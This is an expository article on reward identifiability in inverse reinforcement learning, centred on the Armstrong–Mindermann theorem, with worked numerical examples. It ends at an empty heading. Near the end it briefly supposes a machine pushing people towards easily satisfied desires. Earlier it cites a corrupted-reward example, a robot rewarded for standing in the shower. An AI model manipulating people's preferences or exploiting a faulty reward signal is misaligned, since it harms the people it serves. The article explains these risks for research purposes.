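# The Armstrong–Mindermann theorem and the identifiability of rewards in inverse reinforcement learning

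## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and the ambiguity Ng and Russell found

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine, and its wants are represented by a reward function, which gives a number to each step the agent can take. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000 and noted that it has no unique answer, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour even when the agent never makes a mistake. People do make mistakes, so how well they pursue what they want is a second unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) went further in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proving that an agent's wants and how well it pursues them cannot both be inferred from behaviour alone.

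### The terms and the problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between states by taking actions. For a driver, a state might be a junction and an action a turn. The transition dynamics are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. States, actions and transition dynamics make up an environment. A discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. At γ = 0.5, a reward of 8 three steps away counts for 1 now. A policy is the agent's behaviour, given as the action it takes in each state or the probability that it takes each action there.

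Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and computes a good policy. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer who knows the environment and sees the policy tries to infer the reward function behind it.

Inferring a reward function from a policy also requires some account of how the agent chooses actions given its reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call the rule that turns a reward function into a policy the planner, and it includes any biases the agent has. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls the same thing a behavioural model. A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair if together they produce the observed policy. The simplest planner is the optimal planner, which always picks an action with the highest expected discounted reward. Ng and Russell assumed this planner,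 so they only had to find the reward function.

### Why not just copy the behaviour?

Imitating the demonstrator is often enough, and Skalse and Abate point out that an engineer who uses IRL for this need not care whether the inferred reward matches the demonstrator's real intentions, as long as it helps the imitation. The true reward matters when the aim is to understand the agent, or to act on its behalf in ways it never demonstrated. Armstrong and Mindermann list three such cases, in which a machine must outperform the human, work in new environments, or have goals that people can understand. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's own reason for inferring the reward, which is that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

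Economists have their own tradition of inferring preferences from behaviour, with the same motive. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily that its records hold little evidence of how people would buy cars under a lower tax. With no such behaviour to copy, researchers estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used those preferences to predict choices under other rates. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is at Google Maps, where engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16–24%.

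### Take or wait

A small example shows how little an observer can learn from a choice. A person can take 1 unit of reward now, or wait one step and receive x units. The person plans optimally with a discount factor of 0.5. The observer knows that the immediate reward is 1 and wants to find x.

Waiting is worth 0.5x to this person, and taking is worth 1. If the person waits, 0.5x must be at least 1, so x is at least 2. If x is exactly 2, the options tie and an optimal planner may pick either. The observer learns nothing more by repeating the offer, because someone for whom x is 2.1 and someone for whom it is 2,000 would both wait every time.

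The gap matters once the offer changes. If the delay grows to two steps, waiting is worth 0.25x, so the person should wait only if x is at least 4. An observer who knows only that x is at least 2 cannot predict this choice, and neither can a machine that has learned to copy the first one.

Even this modest bound depends on assumptions about the person's discount factor and how they choose. With a discount factor of 0.9, we could infer from the same behaviour only that x is at least about 1.11. If the person waited out of habit, regardless of what was on offer, we could infer nothing about x.

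### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell put this reasoning into a form that covers any environment with finitely many states and actions. They let the reward depend only on the state, so that a reward function is a column of numbers R, one for each state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem as follows. A policy π is optimal for R exactly when, for every action a,

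(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

where the inequality must hold in every row, that is, in every state.

In this expression, R lists the reward for arriving at each state. P_π is a matrix whose row for a state gives the probability of landing in each state after one step of the observed policy π, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse (I − γP_π)⁻¹ equals the infinite sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so multiplying it by R adds up the reward at a state, the expected reward one step later discounted by γ, the expected reward two steps later discounted by γ², and so on. The result is the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there by following π.

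P_a is the table for taking action a instead. Multiplying the values by P_π gives the value the agent expects after its usual action, and multiplying them by P_a gives the value it expects after taking action a once and then returning to its usual policy. The condition therefore holds exactly when no single departure, in any state, does better than following the policy. By a standard result of Richard Bellman's, a policy that no single departure can improve is optimal.

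The take-or-wait example needs five states: the choice, the immediate payment, the waiting, the late payment, and an end state where nothing more happens. The observed policy waits. In the row for the choice, P_π leads to the waiting state, with value 0.5x, and the table for taking leads to the immediate payment, with value 1, so the row becomes 0.5x − 1 ≥ 0, the same bound as before. In the other four states both actions lead to the same place, so those rows reduce to 0 ≥ 0.

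If R is zero, every row becomes 0 ≥ 0 for any policy in any environment, so every policy is optimal. Any constant reward has the same effect. If every state has reward c, then every state has value c/(1 − γ), and it makes no difference which state the agent moves to next.

The zero reward is one of many solutions. Because the inequalities are linear, doubling a solution or adding two solutions together gives another solution. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the geometry of the solution set. They found that if some reward makes the observed actions strictly better than all the alternatives, infinitely many rewards do, even if rewards that differ only in scale are counted as one. This is because strict inequalities still hold after small enough changes to the reward.

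### Two rules for picking one answer

Ng and Russell proposed two criteria for choosing a single reward function. The first favours a large margin, which is the difference in value between the observed action and the next best one, summed over all states. A good explanation of behaviour, on this view, should make the alternatives look clearly worse. The second criterion penalises large rewards by a weight λ times the sum of their absolute sizes. This pushes the reward in most states to exactly zero and so favours simple explanations. The full problem is to maximise the margin minus the penalty, subject to the optimality condition and a cap on the size of any reward. Without the cap, and with a small λ, scaling up all the rewards would increase the score without limit. The problem is a linear programme, so a computer can solve it quickly.

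Its answer for the take-or-wait example depends on λ, which the observer chooses. With the immediate reward fixed at 1, the margin is 0.5x − 1 and the penalty is λ(1 + x), so each extra unit of x adds 0.5 to the margin and λ to the penalty. With a cap of 10 and the same observed behaviour, the best score is at x = 10 if λ is 0.4, but at x = 2, the smallest value that fits the behaviour, if λ is 0.6.

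The result is stranger if the observer fixes none of the rewards beforehand. When λ is between 0.5 and 1, the selected reward function gives the late payment no value. Under it, the person enjoys the wait itself and dislikes the immediate payment, because rewards one step away are not discounted and so add more margin for the same penalty. When λ is above 1, the selected reward function is zero everywhere.

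Komanduru and Honorio describe the two criteria as choices made to secure a unique solution, and Amin and Singh call any such rule a heuristic. Komanduru and Honorio's own method is guaranteed to return a reward for which the observed policy is optimal, given enough data on the transition dynamics and provided that some reward makes that policy strictly best. The returned reward can still be far from the one the agent has.

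Amin and Singh measured how far the inferred reward can be from the true one. They simulated an agent in mazes on a 10 × 10 grid, with a reward of 10 in one square, 1 in five others and 0 elsewhere. They applied the margin-and-penalty rule to the agent's complete policy in one maze at a time, trying 100 random mazes and ten values of the penalty weight λ. Even with the best combination of maze and λ, the inferred reward was off by more than 5, half the full range, in at least one square.

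Later methods still need a rule of this sort. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) adds constraints based on the differences between better and worse demonstrators, but many rewards may still remain. The method then selects one under which the demonstrators outperform a baseline policy, known or assumed to be much worse, by as much as possible. The premise that the baseline is much worse may well be sound, but it comes from outside the demonstrations.

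### Ambiguity that more observation can remove

Amin and Singh divided the ambiguity according to whether further experiments could reduce it.

Representational ambiguity, as Amin and Singh call it, comes from the choice of scale and zero point for rewards. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to the reward of every state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every possible environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, represent the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment could distinguish the two lists, so Amin and Singh rescale every reward function to run from 0 to 1. They also count a constant reward as representational ambiguity. It fits any behaviour in any number of environments, and they don't require an algorithm to detect it, because an agent with no preferences may act exactly like an agent with some.

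Experimental ambiguity comes from seeing the agent in too few environments. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always walks the shortest way to a certain square. Perhaps only that square is rewarding, or perhaps a second square along the way is mildly rewarding too. Both explanations fit because of where the walls are. If the walls are moved so that the first square is far away and the second is close by, the agent's choice can show which explanation is right.

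The uncertainty about x in the take-or-wait example is entirely experimental, since the known rewards fix the units. The observer can reduce it by changing the transition dynamics. Suppose the late payment arrives only with probability q, so that the person waits only if 0.5qx is at least 1. If the person waits at q = 0.5, then x is at least 4, and if they refuse to wait at q = 0.25, then x is at most 8. Further offers with q between 0.25 and 0.5 narrow the range as far as the observer likes.

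Amin and Singh's algorithm does much the same for a whole reward function. It first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states, with many pairs in each experiment. For every other state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. The odds at which the agent switches give the reward of that state. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error the observer will accept. The observer learns the reward up to scale and an added constant.

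This strong result qualifies the common view of IRL as hopelessly ill-posed, but it requires an observer who can change the agent's environment at will. Amin and Singh themselves think this is unrealistic, and they go on to study observers with a limited set of environments. Most IRL research had not varied the environment at all, according to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Within one environment, other changes to the reward can also go unnoticed. One is potential shaping, which adds to the reward of each step the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one.

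Above all, the agent must plan optimally in every experiment, and the observer must know that it does. When the agent is a person, the observer may be in one of three positions. The first is to know the planner, whether it is optimal or a noisy one that merely picks better actions more often. The observer then has to determine exactly which rewards are compatible with the policy. The second is not to know the planner, and so to look for a planner and a reward that together produce the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even a wide range of environments may not determine which such pair is the true one. The third is to assume the wrong planner, which is called misspecification. The harm then depends on how much a small error about the planner can change the inferred reward.

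## Reward ambiguity when the planner is known

A person who sometimes picks the worse option reveals more about their preferences than an optimal planner does, because such mistakes become rarer as the difference in reward between the options grows. An observer who knows how quickly they become rarer can infer the strength of the preference from how often the person takes each action.

The usual model of such a person is the Boltzmann planner. It picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards. Its choices are almost random when β is near 0 and almost optimal when β is large.

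In the take-or-wait example, waiting for the late payment x is worth 0.5x and taking is worth 1. With β = 1, the logarithm of the probability of waiting divided by the probability of taking equals the value of waiting minus the value of taking. If the person waits 55% of the time, log(0.55/0.45) is about 0.2, so 0.5x − 1 = 0.2 and x = 2.4. If x were 2.1, the person would wait only 51% of the time. The observer can therefore calculate x from noisy behaviour, whereas optimal behaviour gave only a lower bound.

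The closely related entropy-regularised planner maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, which is higher when those probabilities are more even. Its probabilities have the same exponential form, with 1/λ in place of β, but its values account for the randomness of its own later choices. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with connections. A traveller who allows for the chance of missing a connection has reason to take the direct train. In the take-or-wait example the person chooses only once, so the two planners behave identically.

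### One reward for every value function

The observer could find x because every other reward was already known. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what remains undetermined about the reward without that knowledge. In their setting, the agent is entropy-regularised and its reward depends on the state and the action. The observer knows the complete policy, the transition dynamics, the discount factor and λ.

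Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Cao and colleagues proved that exactly one reward function f makes π the agent's best policy and v its value function:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. An entropy-regularised agent takes action a with probability exp((Q(s, a) − v(s))/λ), where Q(s, a) is the reward f(s, a) plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Taking logarithms and solving for f gives the formula. This works for every v, so the policy does not constrain v.

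Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward function has nk values. The policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward λ times the logarithm of the policy. In the take-or-wait example with λ = 1, the reward is then −0.60 for waiting, −0.80 for taking, and 0 for everything afterwards. A person with this reward dislikes both options, likes taking slightly less than waiting, and is indifferent to the late payment, but still waits exactly 55% of the time. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy IRL methods in effect make v constant, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator is myopic.

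More demonstrations of the same kind do not remove the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results from finite environments to general ones, where states and actions can be continuous quantities such as position and speed. It also proves that, for rewards built from a fixed list of features, the squared error in the inferred weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations. The error measure does not count changes in the reward that leave behaviour the same, so this fast rate applies only to what behaviour can reveal about the reward.

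Economists found this ambiguity earlier. In their dynamic discrete choice models, such as John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines, the agent always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that the researcher cannot see. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that with a standard distribution of shocks, this model and the entropy-regularised one produce the same behaviour. A researcher who sees only states and actions therefore cannot tell whether a person chose imprecisely or had a hidden reason. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that such behaviour determines the reward except for one free number per state, nineteen years before Cao and colleagues stated the result for entropy-regularised agents.

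### Rewards that depend on where a step leads

Skalse and Abate, building on a 2023 paper by Skalse and co-authors, let the reward depend on the next state as well. They proved that Boltzmann and entropy-regularised behaviour each determine the reward up to the same two kinds of change.

One source of this ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, for any potential Φ. Averaged over next states, this is the same freedom that Cao and colleagues describe, since replacing one v with another changes the reward by such an average.

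The other kind of change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Suppose the late payment arrives with probability 0.5, and the person assigns a reward of 4.8 to receiving it and 0 to not receiving it. The expected reward is 2.4, so the person still waits 55% of the time. A person with these two rewards swapped would do the same, so the observer cannot tell which outcome the person prefers.

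Cao and colleagues' formula does not show this ambiguity, because a reward that depends only on state and action includes only the average, 2.4. The average is enough for a single environment but not when the probabilities change, which is why Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state as well.

Optimal behaviour reveals less about the reward than a noisy planner's behaviour does. Any value function is again possible, but the rewards only have to make the optimal actions attain that value and the other actions fall short of it by any amount, whereas a noisy planner's action frequencies fix the size of each shortfall. Even this result assumes that the observer sees every optimal action in each state. If the agent breaks ties by always picking the same action, the observer may not learn which other actions are equally good.

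### Why the ambiguity is harmless in the training environment

The reward in the example of the certain late payment of 2.4 can be reshaped by giving the waiting state a potential of 20 and every other state a potential of 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, the step into the waiting state gains 0.5 × 20 = 10. The step out of it loses 20, so the late payment becomes 2.4 − 20 = −17.6. Under the reshaped reward, the person gains by agreeing to wait and is penalized afterwards, but waiting is still worth 10 − 0.5 × 17.6 = 1.2.

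The same cancellation happens along every path. Each state's discounted potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. Only the starting state's potential remains, and it shifts the value of every policy equally. Moving reward between outcomes doesn't change any expected value. Therefore, for both noisy planners, an observer can pick any reward that fits the behaviour and still rank every policy correctly in the environment where they saw the agent.

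When behaviour is optimal, the compatible rewards have the same best policies but usually rank the others differently. This ambiguity doesn't matter to an engineer who wants only the best policy, but it could lead to the wrong choice between two imperfect ones.

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) use this harmlessness in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They treat the logarithm of the observed policy as if it were the reward, and prove that it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. In the example, −0.60 − (−0.80) gives the true difference of 0.2. The method can also predict how the agent would respond if it lost some of its options, for instance if a doctor had fewer treatments to choose from. The dynamics and the discount factor must stay the same.

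### Why it is harmful elsewhere

If the discount factor rises to 0.55, the person becomes slightly more patient. Under the original reward, waiting is then worth 0.55 × 2.4 = 1.32, which is still better than taking 1. Under the reshaped reward, waiting is worth 10 − 0.55 × 17.6 = 0.32, so taking 1 is better. A Boltzmann planner with β = 1 would wait 58% of the time under the original reward and 34% under the reshaped one. Greater patience makes waiting less attractive under the reshaped reward because the later payment has become a penalty.

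A smaller change in the discount factor is no safer. At 0.501, a potential of 20 makes little difference, but a potential of 300 again makes it better to take. Because potentials have no upper limit, there is always some compatible reward under which even a tiny change in the discount factor has a large effect.

Skalse and Abate proved this in general, for any two different discount factors and any environment in which actions affect where the agent goes next. Their measure of how differently two rewards rank policies runs from 0, for identical rankings, to 1, for opposite ones. Whatever policy the observer sees, some pairs of rewards compatible with it have a distance arbitrarily close to 1 under the new discount factor.

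They proved the same for a change in the transition dynamics, even in a single state. If the probability that the uncertain payment arrives rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two people should choose differently, although their past behaviour was identical. The person who wants the payment expects 4.32 and should wait, while the person who hopes to avoid it expects 0.48 and should take the immediate reward.

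These worst-case results show that the compatible rewards include badly misleading ones, but not that a particular algorithm will select them. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm is biased towards simple rewards, the relevant set of candidates may be much smaller. That reduction would come from the algorithm's bias, because the behaviour alone cannot distinguish between compatible rewards.

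### What a second environment adds

The failure of transfer is consistent with another theorem of Cao and colleagues, who proved that two environments are often enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Compatible rewards imply different behavior in a new environment, so an observer who watches the agent there can discard the rewards that don't match what it does.

Suppose the observer knows that taking gives a reward of 1 but does not know u, the reward for starting to wait, or x, the reward received after waiting. If a person with a discount factor of 0.5 waits 55% of the time, the observer can infer that u + 0.5x = 1.2. The original reward (u = 0, x = 2.4) and the reshaped one (u = 10, x = −17.6) both satisfy this equation. If the same person waits 58% of the time at a discount factor of 0.55, then u + 0.55x = 1.32. Subtracting the first equation gives 0.05x = 0.12, so x = 2.4 and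 u = 0.

Cao and colleagues' general condition concerns changes to the reward that would go unnoticed in both environments. Label the environments 1 and 2. By their formula, a change that goes unnoticed in environment 1 must have the form on the left below for some function w₁, and one that goes unnoticed in environment 2 must have the form on the right for some w₂:

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) w₂(s′)

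The pair of environments is "value-distinguishing" if this equation can hold for all states and actions only when w₁ or w₂ is constant. The change in reward is then also constant, and no observer could detect it. The environments may differ in discount factors, transition dynamics or both.

The condition usually holds when the effects of actions vary enough. It fails in the take-or-wait example if the observer knows none of the rewards, because the person makes only one real choice. Observing two environments then gives only two numbers, which are too few to determine the rewards of six different steps.

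Even when the condition holds, small errors in the observed frequencies may change the estimate of x substantially, but they change it less when the environments differ more. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.55, an error of one percentage point in the second waiting frequency shifts the estimate by about 0.8, a third of the true value of x. With 0.5 and 0.9, the same error shifts it by about 0.14.

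Cao and colleagues assume that the reward for each state and action stays the same when the dynamics change. This assumption fails if the person cares about the outcome, because the expected reward for the same action then changes with the probabilities, as it did from 2.4 to 4.32. Changing only the discount factor avoids this problem, but it cannot reveal how the person values each outcome.

Amin and Singh's experiments with an optimal agent recovered the reward only up to scale and a constant. Here, a known λ also fixes the scale, because it sets how much reward corresponds to a given change in the action frequencies. If λ is unknown, the scale is too, because doubling both λ and the reward leaves behaviour the same.

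*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a policy and a noisy follower who responds, such as a ranger planning patrols and a poacher. The follower's choices depend only on its rewards averaged over the leader's possible moves, much as a single agent's choices depend on rewards averaged over next states. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games a leader who sticks to one policy cannot reliably learn enough to plan well, even from unlimited observations. Their algorithm varies the leader's policy to get informative responses. After K interactions, the leader's loss from planning with the inferred reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, which is close to the best possible rate.

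### Doing without a second environment

A deadline can also help identify the reward. If the agent has a fixed number of steps and its reward does not change over time, its last choice reflects only the immediate reward and any final payoff, while earlier choices also reflect later rewards. Comparing them lets the observer separate immediate from later rewards. Cao and colleagues show that this can identify the reward up to a constant if the final payoff is known, every state can occur at the last step, and the actions lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states.

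Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. This helps if the agent's choices connect the states well enough, which they do not in the take-or-wait example. Waiting there always leads to the late payment, so the observer cannot separate enjoyment of the wait from enjoyment of the payment. Adversarial IRL, a popular method designed to learn the reward and the potential separately, relies on the state-only assumption. According to Kang, at its optimum the method recovers the logarithm of the policy, which the observer could have estimated directly. Extracting a reward from that logarithm also requires deterministic dynamics and well-connected states that the data cover.

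Economists usually fix the reward of one action, called the anchor, in every state. In Rust's model the anchor is replacing the engine. How often each other action is chosen relative to the anchor gives the difference in value between the two. The anchor's known reward then determines the value of each state, and the remaining rewards follow. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this to fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy.

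Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it rules out no behaviour. This is right for predictions in the same environment, but for predictions in a new environment, the anchor's value is a factual claim that can be wrong. Suppose the observer in the take-or-wait example mistakenly sets the reward for starting to wait at 10. The 55% waiting frequency then implies a late payment of −17.6, which is the reshaped reward that fails at a discount factor of 0.55.

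If the reward may change over time, a deadline is no longer enough to identify it, because a change in behaviour could come from a change in reward. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, propose choosing the reward that fits the behaviour with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extending each period of constant reward as far as the behaviour allows, and finds the minimum number of changes efficiently. They also propose looking for rewards built from as few features as possible. In their grid-world tests, the inferred rewards transferred better than those of existing methods. This success depends on the true reward changing rarely or using few features, as assumed. Several rewards may also tie for the fewest changes, and the algorithm then returns an arbitrary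 one of them.

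## The Armstrong–Mindermann theorem: reward ambiguity when the planner is unknown

Every method so far for narrowing down the reward has relied on knowing the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that without that knowledge, behaviour places no restriction on the reward. The proof appears in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early version of their Occam's razor paper.

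### The theorem and its proof

The setting otherwise favours the observer, who knows the environment and the person's complete policy, so watching longer would reveal nothing new. There are finitely many states and actions, the reward depends on both, and the policy picks one action in each state. A planner can be any function from reward functions to policies, including one whose policies earn little reward.

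The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.

To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function R, so that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. The policy excludes planners that never produce π, but it excludes no reward function.

Planners other than the one in the proof also make the reward ambiguous. Suppose that in the take-or-wait example the late payment is really worth 2.4, the discount factor is 0.5, and the person plans optimally and waits. At least four other planner–reward pairs are compatible with this behaviour.

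| Planner | Reward function | Why the person waits |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for taking, 2.4 for the late payment | Waiting is worth 1.2, taking 1 |
| Worst-choosing: picks the action with the lowest value | −1 for taking, −2.4 for the late payment | Waiting is worth −1.2, taking −1 |
| Indifferent: follows a fixed list of actions | 0 for everything | Waiting is on the list |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else | Waiting brings 1 at once, taking 0 |
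| Worst-choosing greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else | Waiting brings −1 at once, taking 0 |

A machine working for this person would act to secure the late payment if it used the first pair, and to prevent it if it used the pair with the worst-choosing planner. With the zero reward, it would have no reason to do anything. With the greedy pair, it would act to keep the person doing exactly what they already do.

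### Why more environments do not help

If the observer knows the planner, a second environment is often enough to determine the reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann stress that no number of environments is enough when the planner is unknown.

The negated pair (−p, −R) behaves like (p, R) in every environment. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. Changing the delays, odds or payments therefore can't help an observer tell the pairs apart. If the delay in the example grows to two steps, waiting is worth 0.6 to the optimal planner, which now takes the 1. Under the negated reward, waiting is worth −0.6 and taking the payment is worth −1, so the worst-choosing planner picks the lower value and also takes the payment.

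Observing behavior in more environments can still rule out particular planner-reward pairs. For example, someone who waits one step for a payment, refuses to wait two, but agrees to wait three cannot be an optimal planner who cares only about the payments. The observer would then have to consider biased planners, but each pair with a biased planner also has a negated counterpart that fits the behavior equally well.

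### How badly a machine could do

Suppose a machine acts for the person in a new environment. Under the person's true reward, its regret is the value of the best policy there minus the value of the policy it follows. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret under any reward function with values between −1 and 1. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum that any policy could have.

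The proof uses a reward function R that maximizes the gap G between the values of the best and worst policies. G is also the maximum regret. A policy with value v under R has value −v under −R. Its regret under R is the best value minus v, and its regret under −R is v minus the worst value. The two regrets sum to G, so at least one is G/2 or more. Since R and −R are both compatible with whatever the person did, the observations cannot show which regret applies.

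If the machine must choose between two options, each worth between −1 and 1, always picking the same one risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin halves the worst-case expected regret to 1, and the machine can do that without observing the person.

The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Their learner receives a reward signal that may be wrong, such as the high reward that a household robot registers for standing in the shower. If every true reward and every kind of corruption is possible, then for each explanation of the signal there is another in which the true reward is reversed and the corruption reverses it back. Everitt and colleagues did not find this surprising, since unrestricted corruption leaves no connection between the signal and the true reward. Similarly, an unrestricted planner leaves no connection between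 what a person wants and what they do. The natural response is to restrict the planner, or at least treat some planners as more likely than others.

### Does Occam's razor help?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations would not find the right planner-reward pair, although it usually gets around theorems of this sort. One might expect a simplicity rule to reject a planner that makes the worst choices paired with an inverted reward, since that pair seems contrived. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length depends on the programming language, so they assume a "reasonable" one, in which basic operations such as picking the largest number or inserting a minus sign take little code.

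Under this assumption they proved that the indifferent pair and the two greedy pairs are each at most a fixed number of bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The indifferent planner is that program, and its zero reward takes one more line. The greedy planner also takes one line, and its reward function is the program for the policy plus a check on whether an action matches it.

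Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that a negated pair is about as simple as the original, because it only adds minus signs. A preference for simplicity therefore does little to show whether the person wants or dreads the late payment.

Their remaining claim, that the pair people would endorse as reasonable is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones, is a conjecture. They argue that a reasonable pair contains information the policy lacks about which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. The early version of the paper makes this partly precise by recording, for each state, the immediate reward of the chosen action minus the highest immediate reward available. This number is 0 in every state for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and −1 in every state for the worst-choosing greedy pair. For a realistic pair it varies from state to state, because people make mistakes and because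 planning ahead often means giving up an immediate reward. If a program for both the policy and these numbers must be appreciably longer than a program for the policy alone, then the realistic pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. This condition is unproved, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a simple way of computing the numbers from the policy would undermine it.

Occam's razor also fails to identify the reward when simplicity is measured differently. If the measure counts running time as well as program length, the indifferent pair is still close to the simplest, and so are the greedy pairs if the planner has access to the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs but admits mixtures of them, such as an indifferent planner in half the states and a greedy one in the other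 half.

### An objection to the simplicity argument

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued against the conjecture in 2019. He suggested that the shortest program for a person's policy might work by applying their real planner to their real reward function. In that case, the degenerate pairs, which all contain a program for the policy, would contain the real pair plus some extra code, and so would be slightly longer. This is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved. The fact that the real pair contains more information than the policy doesn't refute his argument either, since the shortest program for anything contains information that its output does not.

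Kokotajlo also thought the argument proved too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions. One could instead put every event into the "initial conditions" and have laws that do nothing. If degenerate pairs defeat Occam's razor for preferences, similar pairs should defeat it for physics too.

Armstrong replied that the two cases have different goals. A physicist who predicts every event correctly has succeeded, and the equivalent for human behaviour is to know the policy, which the theorem assumes is already known. His post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data can change their relative probability, but this hardly matters, because either theory can be used to predict. The same ambiguity does matter for preferences, because a machine that maximises R and one that maximises −R behave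 in opposite ways. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, which requires the right division into laws and conditions.

Armstrong defended the conjecture by replying that nobody has found a simple way to get from a policy to a person's biases, which is some evidence that none exists. That evidence is fairly weak, and Kokotajlo's objection leaves the conjecture open. The objection weakens the result about negation much less. Even if the real pair is the simplest, its negated version is only a few minus signs longer. A simplicity rule that halves a pair's probability for each extra bit would favour the real pair by a fixed factor, perhaps a small one, and more data would not increase that factor.

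It is easy to exclude the twin and the degenerate pairs explicitly. Armstrong worries that other pairs almost as bad would take their place, and that an observer who kept adding exclusions would end up defining the right pair by hand.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are premises that favour one compatible pair over another. These assumptions cannot come from observation, because the pairs they separate predict the same observations. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. The simplest way to express a normative assumption is to change the prior probability of each pair.

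Their example is a contestant at a spelling bee who gets a letter wrong, curses, says "I'm such an idiot" and blushes. The words and the blush are behaviour too, and a suitable planner could produce them whatever the contestant wanted. An observer who assumes that shame and regret usually signal a failure to get what one wants can infer that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. But a machine that applied this assumption crudely might try to minimise expressions of shame. Simplicity becomes useful again here, because it is simpler to suppose that most episodes of shame mean similar things than to interpret each one separately.

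People constantly make such inferences about one another, and they often agree on which of their own and others' actions are irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this ability as "noisy and imperfect, but certainly not random", and they propose training algorithms to reproduce it, though people cannot write down the assumptions they apply.

Looking inside a person's head could help identify their reward function, but only if we could interpret what we found. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and think that the cards favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confident manner that he will win. In this hand, the two possible reward functions are exact negatives of each other. If Alice runs on a program, reading it could show which one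 she has, since one version would estimate her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. But the reader must first know which variables stand for the cards and which for Bob, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

The ambiguity also affects how a machine evaluates its own influence on people. Suppose an advertisement makes the person in the take-or-wait example take the 1. The advertisement may have changed what they want, or it may have overridden their judgement while they still want the late payment. Both explanations fit the behaviour, and a machine that assigns even a small probability to the first may have an incentive to push people towards desires that are easy to satisfy.

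### Learning the planner from data

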